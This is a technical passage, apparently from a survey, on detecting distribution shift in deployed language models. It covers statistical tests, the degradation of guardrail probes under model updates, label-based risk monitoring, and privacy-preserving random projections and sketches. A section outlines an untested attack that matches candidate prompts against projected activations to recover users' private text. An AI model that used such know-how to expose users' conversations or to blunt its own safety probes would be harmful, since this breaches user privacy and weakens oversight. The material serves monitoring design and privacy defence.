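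Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) assumes nothing about shape. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. Then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E stands for the average over pairs of vectors. The first two terms are the average similarity within each window, and the third is twice the average similarity between the windows. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But two weeks of 200,000 vectors form about 80 billion pairs, so in practice an operator would use a random sample or a compressed estimate. Arnal and colleagues also note that kernel methods scale poorly as the number of dimensions grows.

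For sparse features, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of all firings that belong to feature i in the two windows. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

This distance requires only one counter per feature and is easy to interpret, because a distance of 0.03 means that 3% of the firings have moved from some features to others. Having many rare features inflates it. If 65,000 equally common features fire 650,000 times in each window, independently of each other, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.18. The distance also does not reflect which features fire together.

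### Equal means, different covariances

A case with two coordinates shows why this can matter. Suppose that the first coordinate rises when a user writes about chemistry and the second rises when a user asks for step-by-step instructions. Both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the reference month they are independent. In the current month their correlation is 0.8, because the people asking for instructions are now mostly asking about chemistry. The covariance matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, are

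Σ₁ = [1, 0; 0, 1] and Σ₂ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1].

The two means are equal, so the distance between them is zero with or without the covariance adjustment. Each coordinate taken alone also has the same distribution as before, so testing coordinates one at a time cannot detect the change.

The Fréchet distance does detect it. Along the two diagonals of the plane, the current data have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, where the reference data have 1 and 1. The formula reduces to

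F² = (1 − √1.8)² + (1 − √0.2)² ≈ 0.42.

MMD detects it too if the bandwidth suits the data. With h = 1,

MMD² = 0.3333 + 0.3941 − 2 × 0.3459 ≈ 0.036.

With h = 10, the result falls to 0.00006, which is about 600 times smaller. The sampling noise shrinks only by a factor of about 20, so the test becomes much weaker.

Now suppose a sparse feature fires whenever its coordinate is positive. Each of the two features accounts for half of the firings in both months, so the total variation distance between the months is zero. But the share of users for whom both features fire has risen from 25% to about 40%. Counting pairs of features would reveal this, but 65,000 features form about two billion pairs.

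### Tests on images and recommendations

Arnal and colleagues tested single coordinates, namely the ten distances that describe each image. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

T = max |F₀(z) − F₁(z)|,

where F₀(z) and F₁(z) are the shares of reference and current values up to z. They added noise, blur or geometric distortion to some or all of the images and counted how often the test detected it. With 10 images per window, it did so 7.4% of the time; with 100 images, 40.7%; and with 1,000 images, 80.4%. The same test applied to the classifier's outputs detected 4.0%, 24.7% and 59.2%. False alarms stayed below 5%.

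Activations did not improve detection when only the mix of classes changed, because the classifier's outputs already summarise that mix. On clothing pictures, distances computed from the last layer did slightly worse than the outputs, which detected 46.2% of shifts. A language-model monitor might likewise gain little from activations when counting topics would reveal the same change.

Bruin's (2025) Delft thesis, *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, compared statistics over a longer period. Bruin replayed public Amazon fashion reviews from 2015 to 2023, in order, through a recommendation model trained on the earliest ones. The thesis describes this as production data from a deployed system, but its methods section describes a simulation. Bruin tested what the thesis calls vector-based metrics, which measured how far new embeddings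 lay from a running baseline, against metrics that compared whole distributions, including MMD.

The model's AUC fell from 0.99 in the early years to 0.58 in mid-2022. On average, the vector-based metrics crossed a warning level of 0.25 about 87 days before the AUC began to drop, while the distribution-based metrics crossed it 34 days after the drop began. The vector-based metrics also used less memory, 0.02 MB per batch compared with 0.85 MB.

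This comparison favours the vector-based metrics because it used the same threshold for both groups, although their scales behave differently. In a separate experiment, Bruin shuffled the words in texts and measured the embeddings of small language models. With about a quarter of the words shuffled, the vector-based score had reached 0.72 of its range and the distribution-based score only 0.28. A much smaller change is therefore enough to bring the vector-based metrics to a warning level of 0.25. These metrics also raised more false alarms, and they levelled off early, so they could not distinguish a moderate shift from a severe one. A fair comparison would set each metric's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms.

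### Thresholds and false alarms

A permutation test finds such a threshold from the data. The operator pools the two windows, deals the vectors at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this B times. If r of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (B + 1).

If nothing has changed, the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

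This holds only if the vectors are interchangeable when there is no shift. Tokens from one conversation resemble each other, so the operator has to keep each user's vectors together when shuffling instead of shuffling tokens individually. Ordinary weeks also differ a little, and with 200,000 vectors in each window even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

The alternative is to compare this week's statistic with its values in past weeks that had no known problems. Bruin set the threshold at the mean distance over a set of early windows plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which was 1.5 in the fixed version. If the distances in normal weeks follow a bell curve, about 6.7% of them exceed the fixed threshold.

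Testing each instance at the 5% level produces too many false alarms in a large fleet. An operator who tests 200 instances every week should expect ten a week. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each instance a threshold of 0.00025 and keeps the chance of any false alarm that week to at most 5%. A permutation test needs at least 3,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

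Arnal and colleagues applied the same correction to their ten distances. Adding the classifier's outputs as further coordinates gave unimpressive results, which they attributed to the stricter threshold. Testing all 4,096 entries of an activation in 200 instances would lower the threshold to 0.00000006.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the 200 p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/200, and raises an alarm for the k smallest. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms is at most 5%. This suits a fleet whose instances tend to shift together, because if an update gives 40 instances small p-values, the threshold for each rises from 0.00025 to 0.01.

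Neither correction accounts for repeating the test over time. A 5% chance of a false alarm each week becomes 93% over a year. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen δ. A crude version gives half of δ to the first week, a quarter to the second, and so on. With δ = 0.05, the threshold by week 20 is one in 20 million, so hardly any shift would be detected. Better versions combine the evidence from all weeks so far.

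### Probes under shift

Monitoring probe scores avoids many of the problems of working in high dimensions, but the probes can degrade. Kramár and colleagues found that probes needed both new designs and training data from many different settings to be broadly reliable.

A probe's threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks inputs correctly. Suppose the scores of harmless conversations follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the threshold flags 1% of them. If a model update adds 0.5 to every score, harmful or harmless, the AUC stays the same, but the probe now flags 3.4% of harmless conversations. With the same users across the fleet of 200 instances, each having one conversation a week, false flags rise from 2,000 to about 6,800 a week.

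*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem by scoring the same prompts before and after an update. In one update, from the base model Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate stayed within the paper's cut-off of a factor of two. The paper also cites a finding that pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, lowers the rate at which a frozen probe flags prompts. An operator therefore has to recheck both the threshold and the AUC after an update. If the probe itself has failed, Duan suggests trying the least demanding repairs first, starting with realigning the activations, which needs no labels, and ending with retraining on labelled data.

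Small numerical differences between servers matter much less. Batch size and number format slightly change the activations that a model computes for the same prompt. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran each under the others. On activations from the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. The changes were symmetric, so they would largely cancel in a fleet-wide count. The model's choice of next token was less stable, so activations collected while it writes its answer may differ more. Khatri's results don't show how rounding affects the Mahalanobis distance, which can magnify changes too small to affect a probe.

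### Shifts that do harm

A detected shift is not necessarily harmful. Usage changes when a school term begins or a customer opens an office in another country, and the model may handle the new requests as well as the old ones. With enough data, all the tests described so far can detect such changes, but none measures whether the model's answers have got worse.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to detect only harmful shifts. D3M monitors a classifier by measuring how much plausible variants of it disagree. Variants that fit the training data equally well should agree on familiar inputs and disagree where the data did little to constrain their predictions.

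D3M first trains a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over class scores instead of fixed scores. Sampling from this distribution gives K alternative sets of predictions for a batch of m inputs. The statistic is the largest disagreement with the network's usual predictions,

φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ},

where ȳᵢ is the usual prediction for input i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th alternative, and the term in braces counts as 1 when they differ. Repeating this on many batches of held-out normal data shows how large φ usually is. In deployment, D3M raises an alarm if φ for the new inputs is at or above the 1 − α quantile of those values, for a chosen false-alarm rate α. It needs no labels at this stage and no access to the training data.

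The table shows how often several methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, with 50 inputs and α = 0.10. The heart-disease records and the Camelyon17 tissue images come from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of a standard set of photographs.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
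| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Classifier trained to tell the two samples apart | 98% | 4% | 59% |

Detectron did better on two of the three datasets, but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune a model during monitoring. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart-disease data.

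To test harmless change, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years. The model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods detected the shift.

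D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. If the correct answer to a familiar-looking input changes, all the variants can agree on the wrong answer. A chat model also has no fixed list of classes, so D3M would most naturally be used to monitor a probe that classifies activations. An alarm would then indicate that the probe had become unreliable, but it would not measure the quality of the model's answers.

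Measuring harm directly requires some labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few labelled answers with many unlabelled ones. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if it is wrong, and the risk Rₜ is the expected loss at step t. A second model guesses the labels of all the answers. The estimate of the risk is

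R̂ₜ = η · (mean guessed loss, unlabelled answers) + (mean true loss, labelled answers) − η · (mean guessed loss, labelled answers).

The two terms with the factor η cancel on average, so poor guesses do not bias the estimate. Good guesses make it more precise, and the method adjusts η to how good they have been. It then averages the estimates over all steps so far and computes a lower bound Lₜ on the true average risk. The bound comes from a sequential method, so it holds at all steps at once with a chosen probability. The alarm sounds when

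Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where U₀ is an upper bound on the risk before deployment and ε is the increase that the operator tolerates. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, whatever the quality of the second model.

In a test on a small language model, Zhang and colleagues gave the method one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step and switched to harder questions at step 200. The true average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a version that used only the labelled answers did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 guessed the labels, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate test on images, a method that used no labels never raised an alarm.

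The experiments generally used δ = 0.25. Across 200 instances, that would allow up to 50 false alarms over the whole monitoring period. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the fleet to 5% would require δ = 0.00025 for each instance and would delay the alarms. The labels must also come from a random sample of the traffic, so someone has to read conversations that a customer's contract may bar the vendor from seeing.

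The average over all past steps causes a further delay. If a service runs normally for t₀ steps and its risk then rises by Δ, the average passes the tolerated level only after another

t₀ · ε / (Δ − ε)

steps. With an increase of twice the tolerance, a service that has run well for a year can run badly for another year before even its true average risk passes the limit. Restarting the average every month would shorten this delay, but each restart begins a new test with its own chance of a false alarm.

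## Random projection of activations

Many difficulties in testing activations arise because each vector has 4,096 entries. A random projection replaces them with a few hundred random weighted sums of the entries. It roughly preserves the distances between vectors, so tests that depend on distance still work. Reducing 4,096 entries to 256 does not ensure that the text stays private from someone who has the model, and the existing proofs of privacy depend on added noise or on strict conditions on the data.

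### From 4,096 numbers to 256

The operator chooses a seed, which is a short random number, and sends it to every instance. Each instance feeds the seed to the same pseudorandom generator and so obtains the same matrix P, with k rows and d columns. The entries of P are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For a pooled activation a, the instance reports the k numbers

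z = Pa.

With d = 4,096 and k = 256, this takes about a million multiplications per user, and a week of reports from the fleet of 200 instances shrinks from 1.6 gigabytes to about 100 megabytes. Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues (2020) use the same construction in *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* to shorten the messages that organisations send when they train a model together. They point out that the organisations need to share only the seed, not the matrix.

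Projection is linear, so the average of the projected vectors equals the projection of the average. An aggregator can therefore add the reports from all 200 instances to get the projection of the fleet-wide sum. Projecting from 4,096 entries to 256 also shrinks the covariance matrix from about 8.4 million distinct numbers to about 33,000. One instance's 1,000 weekly vectors are enough to estimate an invertible matrix of the smaller size.

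An analyst can estimate how far the average activation moved along a known direction, such as the one a probe uses, even though the individual entries of z are not interpretable. To do this, the analyst projects the direction with P and takes the inner product of the result with the projected shift. At k = 256, the error is about 6% of the shift's total length.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

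The lemma, which Johnson and Lindenstrauss published in 1984, covers any n points in d dimensions and any η between 0 and 1. In its standard modern form, if

k ≥ 4 ln n / (η²/2 − η³/3),

then with positive probability a random matrix P satisfies

(1 − η)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Px − Py‖² ≤ (1 + η)‖x − y‖²

for every pair of points x and y at once. The original dimension d does not appear in the condition.

The proof begins with one fixed vector u of length 1. Each entry of Pu is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Hence k‖Pu‖² is a sum of k squared standard Gaussians, which has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Its average is k, so ‖Pu‖² is 1 on average. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the sum gives

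Pr[‖Pu‖² > 1 + η] ≤ exp(−k(η²/4 − η³/6)),

and the same bound holds for the chance of falling below 1 − η.

Let u be the difference between two of the points, divided by its length. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each can fail in two ways. The chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of these chances, n(n − 1) exp(−k(η²/4 − η³/6)). With k as in the lemma, the exponential is at most 1/n², so the sum is less than 1 and some matrix works for all pairs.

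### Choosing k

For the average activations of 200 instances and η = 0.2, the lemma requires k of about 1,220. At that k, all 19,900 squared pairwise distances should stay within 20% of their original values, and the distances themselves within about 10%. The lemma guarantees this with a probability of only 1 in 200, but the exponential bounds it uses overstate the risk. Under the exact chi-squared distribution, the chance that any distance falls outside these limits is about 3% or less.

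The number of points has little effect on k. Preserving the distances among all 200,000 users' vectors instead of 200 averages raises it only to about 2,820. Accuracy has much more effect, since η = 0.1 requires a k of about 4,540 even for 200 averages, which is larger than the activation's original dimension.

An operator who only wants to know how far the fleet's average moved this week needs far fewer dimensions. For one difference, the squared length after projection has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), which is about 9% at k = 256, so the length itself is off by about 4%. That is accurate enough for an alarm but less suitable for grouping instances by similarity, because about three of the 19,900 squared pairwise distances would be wrong by more than 35%.

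These errors do not average out over time if the seed stays the same. A direction that P happens to shorten by 10% is 10% shorter every week. If the instances have kept their original vectors, an operator can check a suspicious result by having them repeat the comparison with a second seed.

### Effects on the power of a test

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real shift. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) studies a test that projects two samples to k dimensions, then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance between their averages, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sample sizes. This statistic can be computed even when there are fewer vectors than original dimensions, as long as k is no larger than n, the total number of vectors minus two.

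For Gaussian data and two windows of equal size, the power at a false-alarm rate α is approximately

Φ(−z + ¼ √((1 − y)/(2y)) · Δₖ² · √n),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution, z is its 1 − α quantile (1.645 for α = 5%), y = k/n, and Δₖ² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the true means after projection. If nothing has changed, Δₖ² is 0 and the formula gives α. Projection can never make Δₖ² larger than the distance between the unprojected means. It can make it much smaller, depending on where the activations vary and where the shift lies.

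The table gives approximate distances for k = 256 when the total variance is 1. Each figure is a multiple of the squared length of the shift.

| Variance of the activations | Direction of the shift | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all 4,096 directions | Any | 4,096 | 256 |
| 90% in 50 directions | Random | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% in 50 directions | Within those 50 | 56 | 54 |

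When the variance is equal in all directions, projection keeps only k/d, or one sixteenth, of the separation. When most of the variance lies in 50 directions, the projected test can estimate which combinations of the 256 numbers are noisy and discount them, so a randomly oriented shift stands out eight times as clearly as it does under equal variance. If the shift lies within the noisy directions, projection loses almost nothing, but the separation was small before projection.

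Lopes and colleagues measure this concentration by an effective dimension, tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖², where tr(Σ) is the total variance and ‖Σ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix Σ. It ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to d, when the variance is equal in all directions. They prove that their test beats a leading test based on unprojected averages when the number of vectors grows faster than the effective dimension. In simulations with 50 vectors per sample and 200 dimensions, their test also beat MMD. It performed best in the three settings with correlated entries, but lost to a test that scales each entry separately in the two without correlation.

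The comparisons assume that the shift points in a random direction, but real shifts in usage may not. If users differ mainly by topic, a new topic will probably move the average along directions in which activations already vary a lot, as in the last row of the table.

Testing every direction at once also makes a small shift in one direction hard to detect. Suppose that all entries vary independently with the same standard deviation, and that one entry shifts by 0.2 standard deviations at a single instance. With 1,000 vectors in each week, a test of that entry alone would find a difference of 4.5 standard errors. The projected test spreads the shift over 256 numbers, each of which also contains noise from all 4,096 entries. Its power is 5.6%, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. By Lopes and colleagues' formula, the test on unprojected averages reaches only 7.7%, so most of the loss comes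 from testing every direction rather than from projection. If the same shift appeared at all 200 instances, the projected test on the pooled data would almost certainly detect it.

The best k for a single instance is larger than 256. Lopes and colleagues show that when the variance is equal in all directions, the optimal k is half the number of vectors, or about 1,000 for two weeks of data. With k = 256, the term that determines power is about two thirds of its best value.

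Projection also makes thresholds more reliable, because random weighted sums of many entries tend to be approximately Gaussian even when the entries are not. Lopes and colleagues compared groups of about 50 cancer patients on sets of about 100 genes. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, their projection test raised false alarms in 0.8% of comparisons between patients with the same cancer, compared with 3% for the test that scales each gene separately.

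### Matching candidate prompts

An attacker who has the model and the seed can test guesses about the text behind a report by running candidate prompts through the model, pooling and projecting the activations, and comparing the results with the report. A projection from 4,096 to 256 dimensions sends infinitely many vectors to the same point, so nobody can recover an arbitrary vector from its projection, but the attacker only has to consider vectors produced by text that somebody might have typed. Nobody appears to have published this attack on projected activations, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

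Only the right candidate matches the report up to rounding error, because projection preserves distances, which is also why projected activations are useful for monitoring. At k = 256, a wrong candidate has a less than 10⁻³⁵ chance of appearing at under half its true distance, so the attacker can try billions of candidates without meeting a misleading match.

Suppose an attacker knows that someone pasted a company's standard dismissal letter into the model and wants to know whose name it contained. With a report on that one conversation, the attacker can try each employee's name in the letter and see which result matches the report. The report's 256 16-bit numbers hold 4,096 bits, enough in principle to distinguish all prompts of up to about 230 tokens. The attacker may not need a list of employees, since a known projection adds only one linear step to the gradient-descent attack by Dong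 and colleagues.

A report on a whole week of one user's activity is harder to match, since the attacker would have to guess the entire week. An inexact match can still reveal the topic, because a report close to that of a typical tax question probably came from someone asking about tax. Averaging over users helps no more than it did without projection, because subtracting one sum from another still isolates a single user's projected vector.

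### Keeping the matrix secret

An attacker who does not know the projection matrix P cannot project candidate vectors. However, keeping P secret does not provide differential privacy if the same P is applied to more than one vector. Two users with identical pooled activations produce identical reports, but if one user's activations change, the reports differ. An observer can tell these two datasets apart with near certainty, so no useful ε and δ satisfy the definition.

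*LoRA and Privacy* (Hu, Düngler and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a related procedure that multiplies the data by PᵀP. If the data form a matrix, some pairs of neighbouring datasets have no possible output in common, but for a single vector the secret matrix alone can give a guarantee, provided that neighbouring datasets produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. One fleet-wide average could meet that condition, since one user hardly changes it. Two weekly averages under the same secret matrix form a matrix with two rows, so the single-vector guarantee does not cover them.

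Hu and colleagues tested the negative result on LoRA, whose first training step is a projection of this type. Their attacker chose one image, knew all the other training images, and had to tell whether the training had used the chosen one. Over 2,000 trials, the attack's AUC was above 0.99 at every projection size. Such an attacker is unusually strong, but differential privacy has to hold even against someone with that knowledge.

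A secret matrix works better when it mixes data from different users instead of the entries within one user's activations. Blocki, Blum and colleagues explain the idea in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (2012), using a list of zeros and ones, one per person. The procedure multiplies each value by its own secret standard Gaussian number and publishes the total, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance equal to the number of ones. Changing one person's zero to a one raises the variance by 1, which is easy to notice if the variance was 0 before and almost impossible to notice if it was 10,000.

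For activations, let A be a matrix with one row per user, and let M be a secret Gaussian matrix with r rows and one column per user. Each row of MA is a random blend of all the users' vectors. The release allows an analyst to estimate the covariance matrix, because (MA)ᵀ(MA)/r is close to AᵀA. It hides any one user if the others supply enough variation in every direction. The precise condition concerns the singular values of A, whose squares measure the amount of data along each of its independent directions. Blocki and colleagues require all of them to be at least

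w = (16/ε) √(r ln(2/δ)) · ln(16r/δ).

For the fleet of 200 instances, with r = 256, ε = 1 and δ = 1/200,000, w is about 18,900. The smallest singular value cannot exceed 7, because the 200,000 vectors have length at most 1 and the squares of the 4,096 singular values therefore sum to at most 200,000. The algorithm of Blocki and colleagues can raise the singular values artificially, but at this scale the amount added would swamp the data. Blocki and colleagues use ordinary Gaussian noise for the mean, which is what most shift tests compare.

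Later analyses ask for much less. Lev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism*, study the release of MA plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For users' vectors of length at most 1, let γ = σ² + λ, where λ is the square of the smallest singular value of A. When γ is large enough, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε ≤ r/(2γ²) + √(2r ln(1/δ))/γ.

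The same r, ε and δ now require γ of about 81. The users' data could supply as much as 49 of that, but only if activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions. If activations hardly vary in even one direction, λ is close to 0 and nearly all of γ has to come from the noise. Lev and colleagues give an extreme case in which every row of A but one is zero. Without noise, every row of MA is then a multiple of the nonzero row, which exposes that row's direction.

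Such guarantees depend on the number of rows in the sketch, how the noise is calibrated, and the kind of random matrix used. *The Fast Mixing Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) treats each row as a separate release, so its bound on privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of rows. A more accurate sketch has more rows and therefore needs more protection. *The Normal Distributions Indistinguishability Spectrum and its Application to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2023) calibrates the noise to leverage, a measure of how far one record stands out from the rest, and reports that this compares favourably with using the smallest singular value. Matrices made mostly of zeros are faster to multiply by and preserve distances, but *Randomness Efficient Fast-Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform with Applications in Differential Privacy and Compressed Sensing* (2014) shows that several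 well-known designs of this type fail to preserve differential privacy.

### Publishing the matrix and adding noise

The alternative is to assume that everyone knows P and to let noise do all the protecting. The algorithm of Heikkilä and colleagues has four steps:

1. Each party shortens its vectors to a length of at most C.
2. It multiplies them by the matrix from the shared seed.
3. It adds a share of Gaussian noise.
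4. A secure protocol adds up the results.

The required noise, whose calibration belongs with the treatment of repeated reporting, is proportional to the most that one vector can change the sum.

Before projection, that maximum is C. Afterwards it may be larger, since P lengthens some vectors. Heikkilä and colleagues therefore choose a new limit C̃ that a projected vector of length C exceeds with probability at most δ′:

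Pr[Γ(k/2, 2C²/k) ≤ C̃²] ≥ 1 − δ′.

Here Γ is a gamma distribution with the given shape and scale, which is a rescaled version of the chi-squared distribution from the lemma's proof. If the noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for vectors of length up to C̃, the whole procedure is (ε, δ + δ′)-differentially private. With C = 1, k = 256 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, C̃ is about 1.22, so the noise has to be about 22% larger than for vectors of length up to C.

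In the theorem, δ′ is a probability over the random draw of the matrix P, for data chosen without knowledge of P. The protection is weaker for a fleet that keeps one public seed for months, because P is then known. A matrix of this size makes some vectors of length 1 about five times as long, and a hostile customer could look for prompts that produce vectors close to these. To cap every user's influence whatever the matrix, an instance can measure each user's vector again after projection and shorten it if it exceeds the limit. This also removes δ′, and the limit can even be set to 1. About half of the vectors of length 1 would then be shortened, by about 3.5% on average, which slightly distorts the average but avoids the extra noise. The instance has to project each user's vector separately, because shortening is not a linear operation.

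Projecting with a public matrix adds nothing to the privacy proof, but it reduces the damage from the noise. For a fixed standard deviation per entry, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is proportional to the square root of the number of entries. The noise is therefore a quarter as long in 256 dimensions as in 4,096, or about 30% as long with the extra 22%, while the shift keeps roughly its original length. Heikkilä and colleagues found a similar benefit when training an image classifier with about 900,000 parameters at ε = 1.7. Projecting the updates cut the number of encrypted values by several orders of magnitude, with a modest loss of accuracy. Their guarantee protects single training examples, and they did not test for distribution shift.

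*Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2012) gives an earlier privacy proof for projection followed by noise, but its guarantee covers an even smaller unit, one attribute of one user. That is unsuitable for activations, where a different prompt can change all 4,096 entries at once, though it suits a table in which each column records a separate fact.

### Reporting only the signs

An instance can shorten its report further by sending only whether each projected number is positive or negative. At k = 256, that takes 32 bytes per vector instead of 512. Li and Li (2023), in *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections*, build on a classical result about such signs. If θ is the angle between two vectors, then

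Pr[the j-th signs agree] = 1 − θ/π.

Each row of P defines a random plane through the origin, and the two vectors get different signs when the plane passes between them. Multiplying the share of differing signs by π gives an estimate of the angle θ between the vectors, with variance θ(π − θ)/k for k signs. With 256 signs, two vectors 60 degrees apart differ in about 85, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 5 degrees. The signs carry no information about the vectors' lengths.

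The average of many users' signs gives the share of users on each side of each plane, and a monitor can track these 256 shares directly. With 1,000 users, chance moves each share by about 1.6 percentage points. Signs do not add up as projections do, so their average is not the sign of the users' average projection.

Dropping the magnitudes does little to stop candidate matching. The right prompt still matches all 256 signs, while a wrong prompt whose activation is 10 degrees away differs in about 14. Li and Li therefore flip some of the signs at random. They observe that a small change in the data usually doesn't change a sign unless the projected number is close to zero, so most signs need less flipping than the standard method applies. In their experiments on search and classification, adding noise to full projections needed an ε of about 20 to give good results. Signs gave better results,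 especially at ε between 5 and 10.

These values don't carry over to a fleet of language models, because Li and Li also protect a change in one entry of the vector. Replacing one user's activity with another's can change about half the signs, so the small-change argument no longer helps. An instance that protected all of a user's signs with ε = 5, divided evenly among them, would have to flip each one with a probability of 49.5%, which is almost a coin toss. Li and Li report excellent results below ε = 0.5 under individual differential privacy, a relaxed definition that holds only for the dataset in use. They acknowledge that it is not strictly differential privacy. BinaryShield also uses sign bits, but to match attack prompts, not to measure a shift.

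### One matrix for 200 instances

Two reports can be compared only if they use the same projection matrix. With two independent matrices, even identical activations produce unrelated reports, about as far apart as the reports of two perpendicular vectors under a shared matrix. All 200 instances therefore have to keep using the same seed, which is as easy to leak as a shared secret rotation. Li and Li assume a public matrix partly because, under local privacy, the aggregator normally creates and distributes it. A fleet that compares projected activations therefore usually has to publish the matrix and add noise.

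An instance that compares its activations only with its own from earlier weeks can use a private projection matrix and report only the size of the change, but the operator then loses the fleet-wide count that makes rare patterns visible. Hardware enclaves could keep a shared matrix secret if the customers trust the hardware.

Instances can mix users without sharing a secret. Each instance draws its own columns of M for its own users, and the instances' results sum to MA for the whole fleet. That sum gives fleet-wide covariances but doesn't allow comparisons between instances. Each instance also has to send about a million numbers, and the aggregator must see only the sum across instances, because mixing one instance's 1,000 users hides each user far less than mixing 200,000.

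## Mergeable sketches of feature counts and distributions

A random projection is one kind of linear sketch, a short summary that an instance computes by multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix. Linear sketches also work for long lists of counts, such as how often each sparse autoencoder feature fired in a week, and, with one extra step, for whole distributions of activations. If S is the matrix and x and y are two vectors, then for any numbers α and β

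S(αx + βy) = αSx + βSy.

Adding the sketches of 200 instances therefore gives exactly the sketch that one machine would have computed from their pooled data. Subtracting last month's sketch from this month's gives the sketch of the difference between the two months. Both operations require all the instances to use the same S.

### CountSketch by hand

CountSketch, which Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton introduced in 2002, compresses a list of counts into a small table. It uses hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn a name into a random-looking number, so every instance gets the same number for the same feature. *Privacy for Free* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how to store and estimate counts. To store a feature's count, the instance uses one hash function in each row to choose a bin and another to choose a sign, then multiplies the count by the sign and adds the result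 to the bin. To estimate the count, the aggregator reads the feature's bin in every row, multiplies each value by the feature's sign in that row, and takes the median.

Here are five features with their counts in two months, and the bins and signs the hash functions assigned them in a table of three rows with three bins each.

| Feature | Last month | This month | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
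| Tax | 50 | 50 | bin 1, + | bin 3, − | bin 2, + |
| Cooking | 20 | 22 | bin 2, − | bin 1, + | bin 3, + |
| Chemistry | 5 | 25 | bin 2, + | bin 2, − | bin 1, + |
| Poetry | 8 | 7 | bin 3, + | bin 1, − | bin 2, − |
| Football | 12 | 12 | bin 3, − | bin 2, + | bin 3, − |

In row 1, cooking and chemistry share bin 2, so last month's value there is −20 + 5 = −15. The full sketches are:

| Row | Last month | This month | Difference |
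|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, −15, −4 | 50, 3, −5 | 0, 18, −1 |
| 2 | 12, 7, −50 | 15, −13, −50 | 3, −20, 0 |
| 3 | 5, 42, 8 | 25, 43, 10 | 20, 1, 2 |

For last month's tax count, the three rows give estimates of 50, 50 and 42, and the median, 50, is correct. For chemistry, they give −15, −7 and 5. The median, −7, is far from the true count of 5 because larger counts share chemistry's bins. In the difference column, however, the chemistry estimates are 18, 20 and 20, and their median is the true increase of 20. The counts that stayed the same cancel out in the difference, which makes linear sketches well suited to detecting change.

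Random signs make the other features' contributions to a bin cancel on average. With about 1/μ² bins per row, the error of an estimate is unlikely to exceed μ times the Euclidean length of the full vector of counts. Adding rows makes errors above this bound less likely. The sketch therefore preserves large counts but may lose small ones.

### From single counts to total variation distance

Total variation distance may consist almost entirely of small differences between feature shares. An aggregator that estimated 65,000 differences from a CountSketch and summed their absolute values would also accumulate the error in each estimate. Cormode and Ting (2025) solve this problem in *Federated Data Distribution Shift Estimation* by multiplying the counts by random weights before sketching them.

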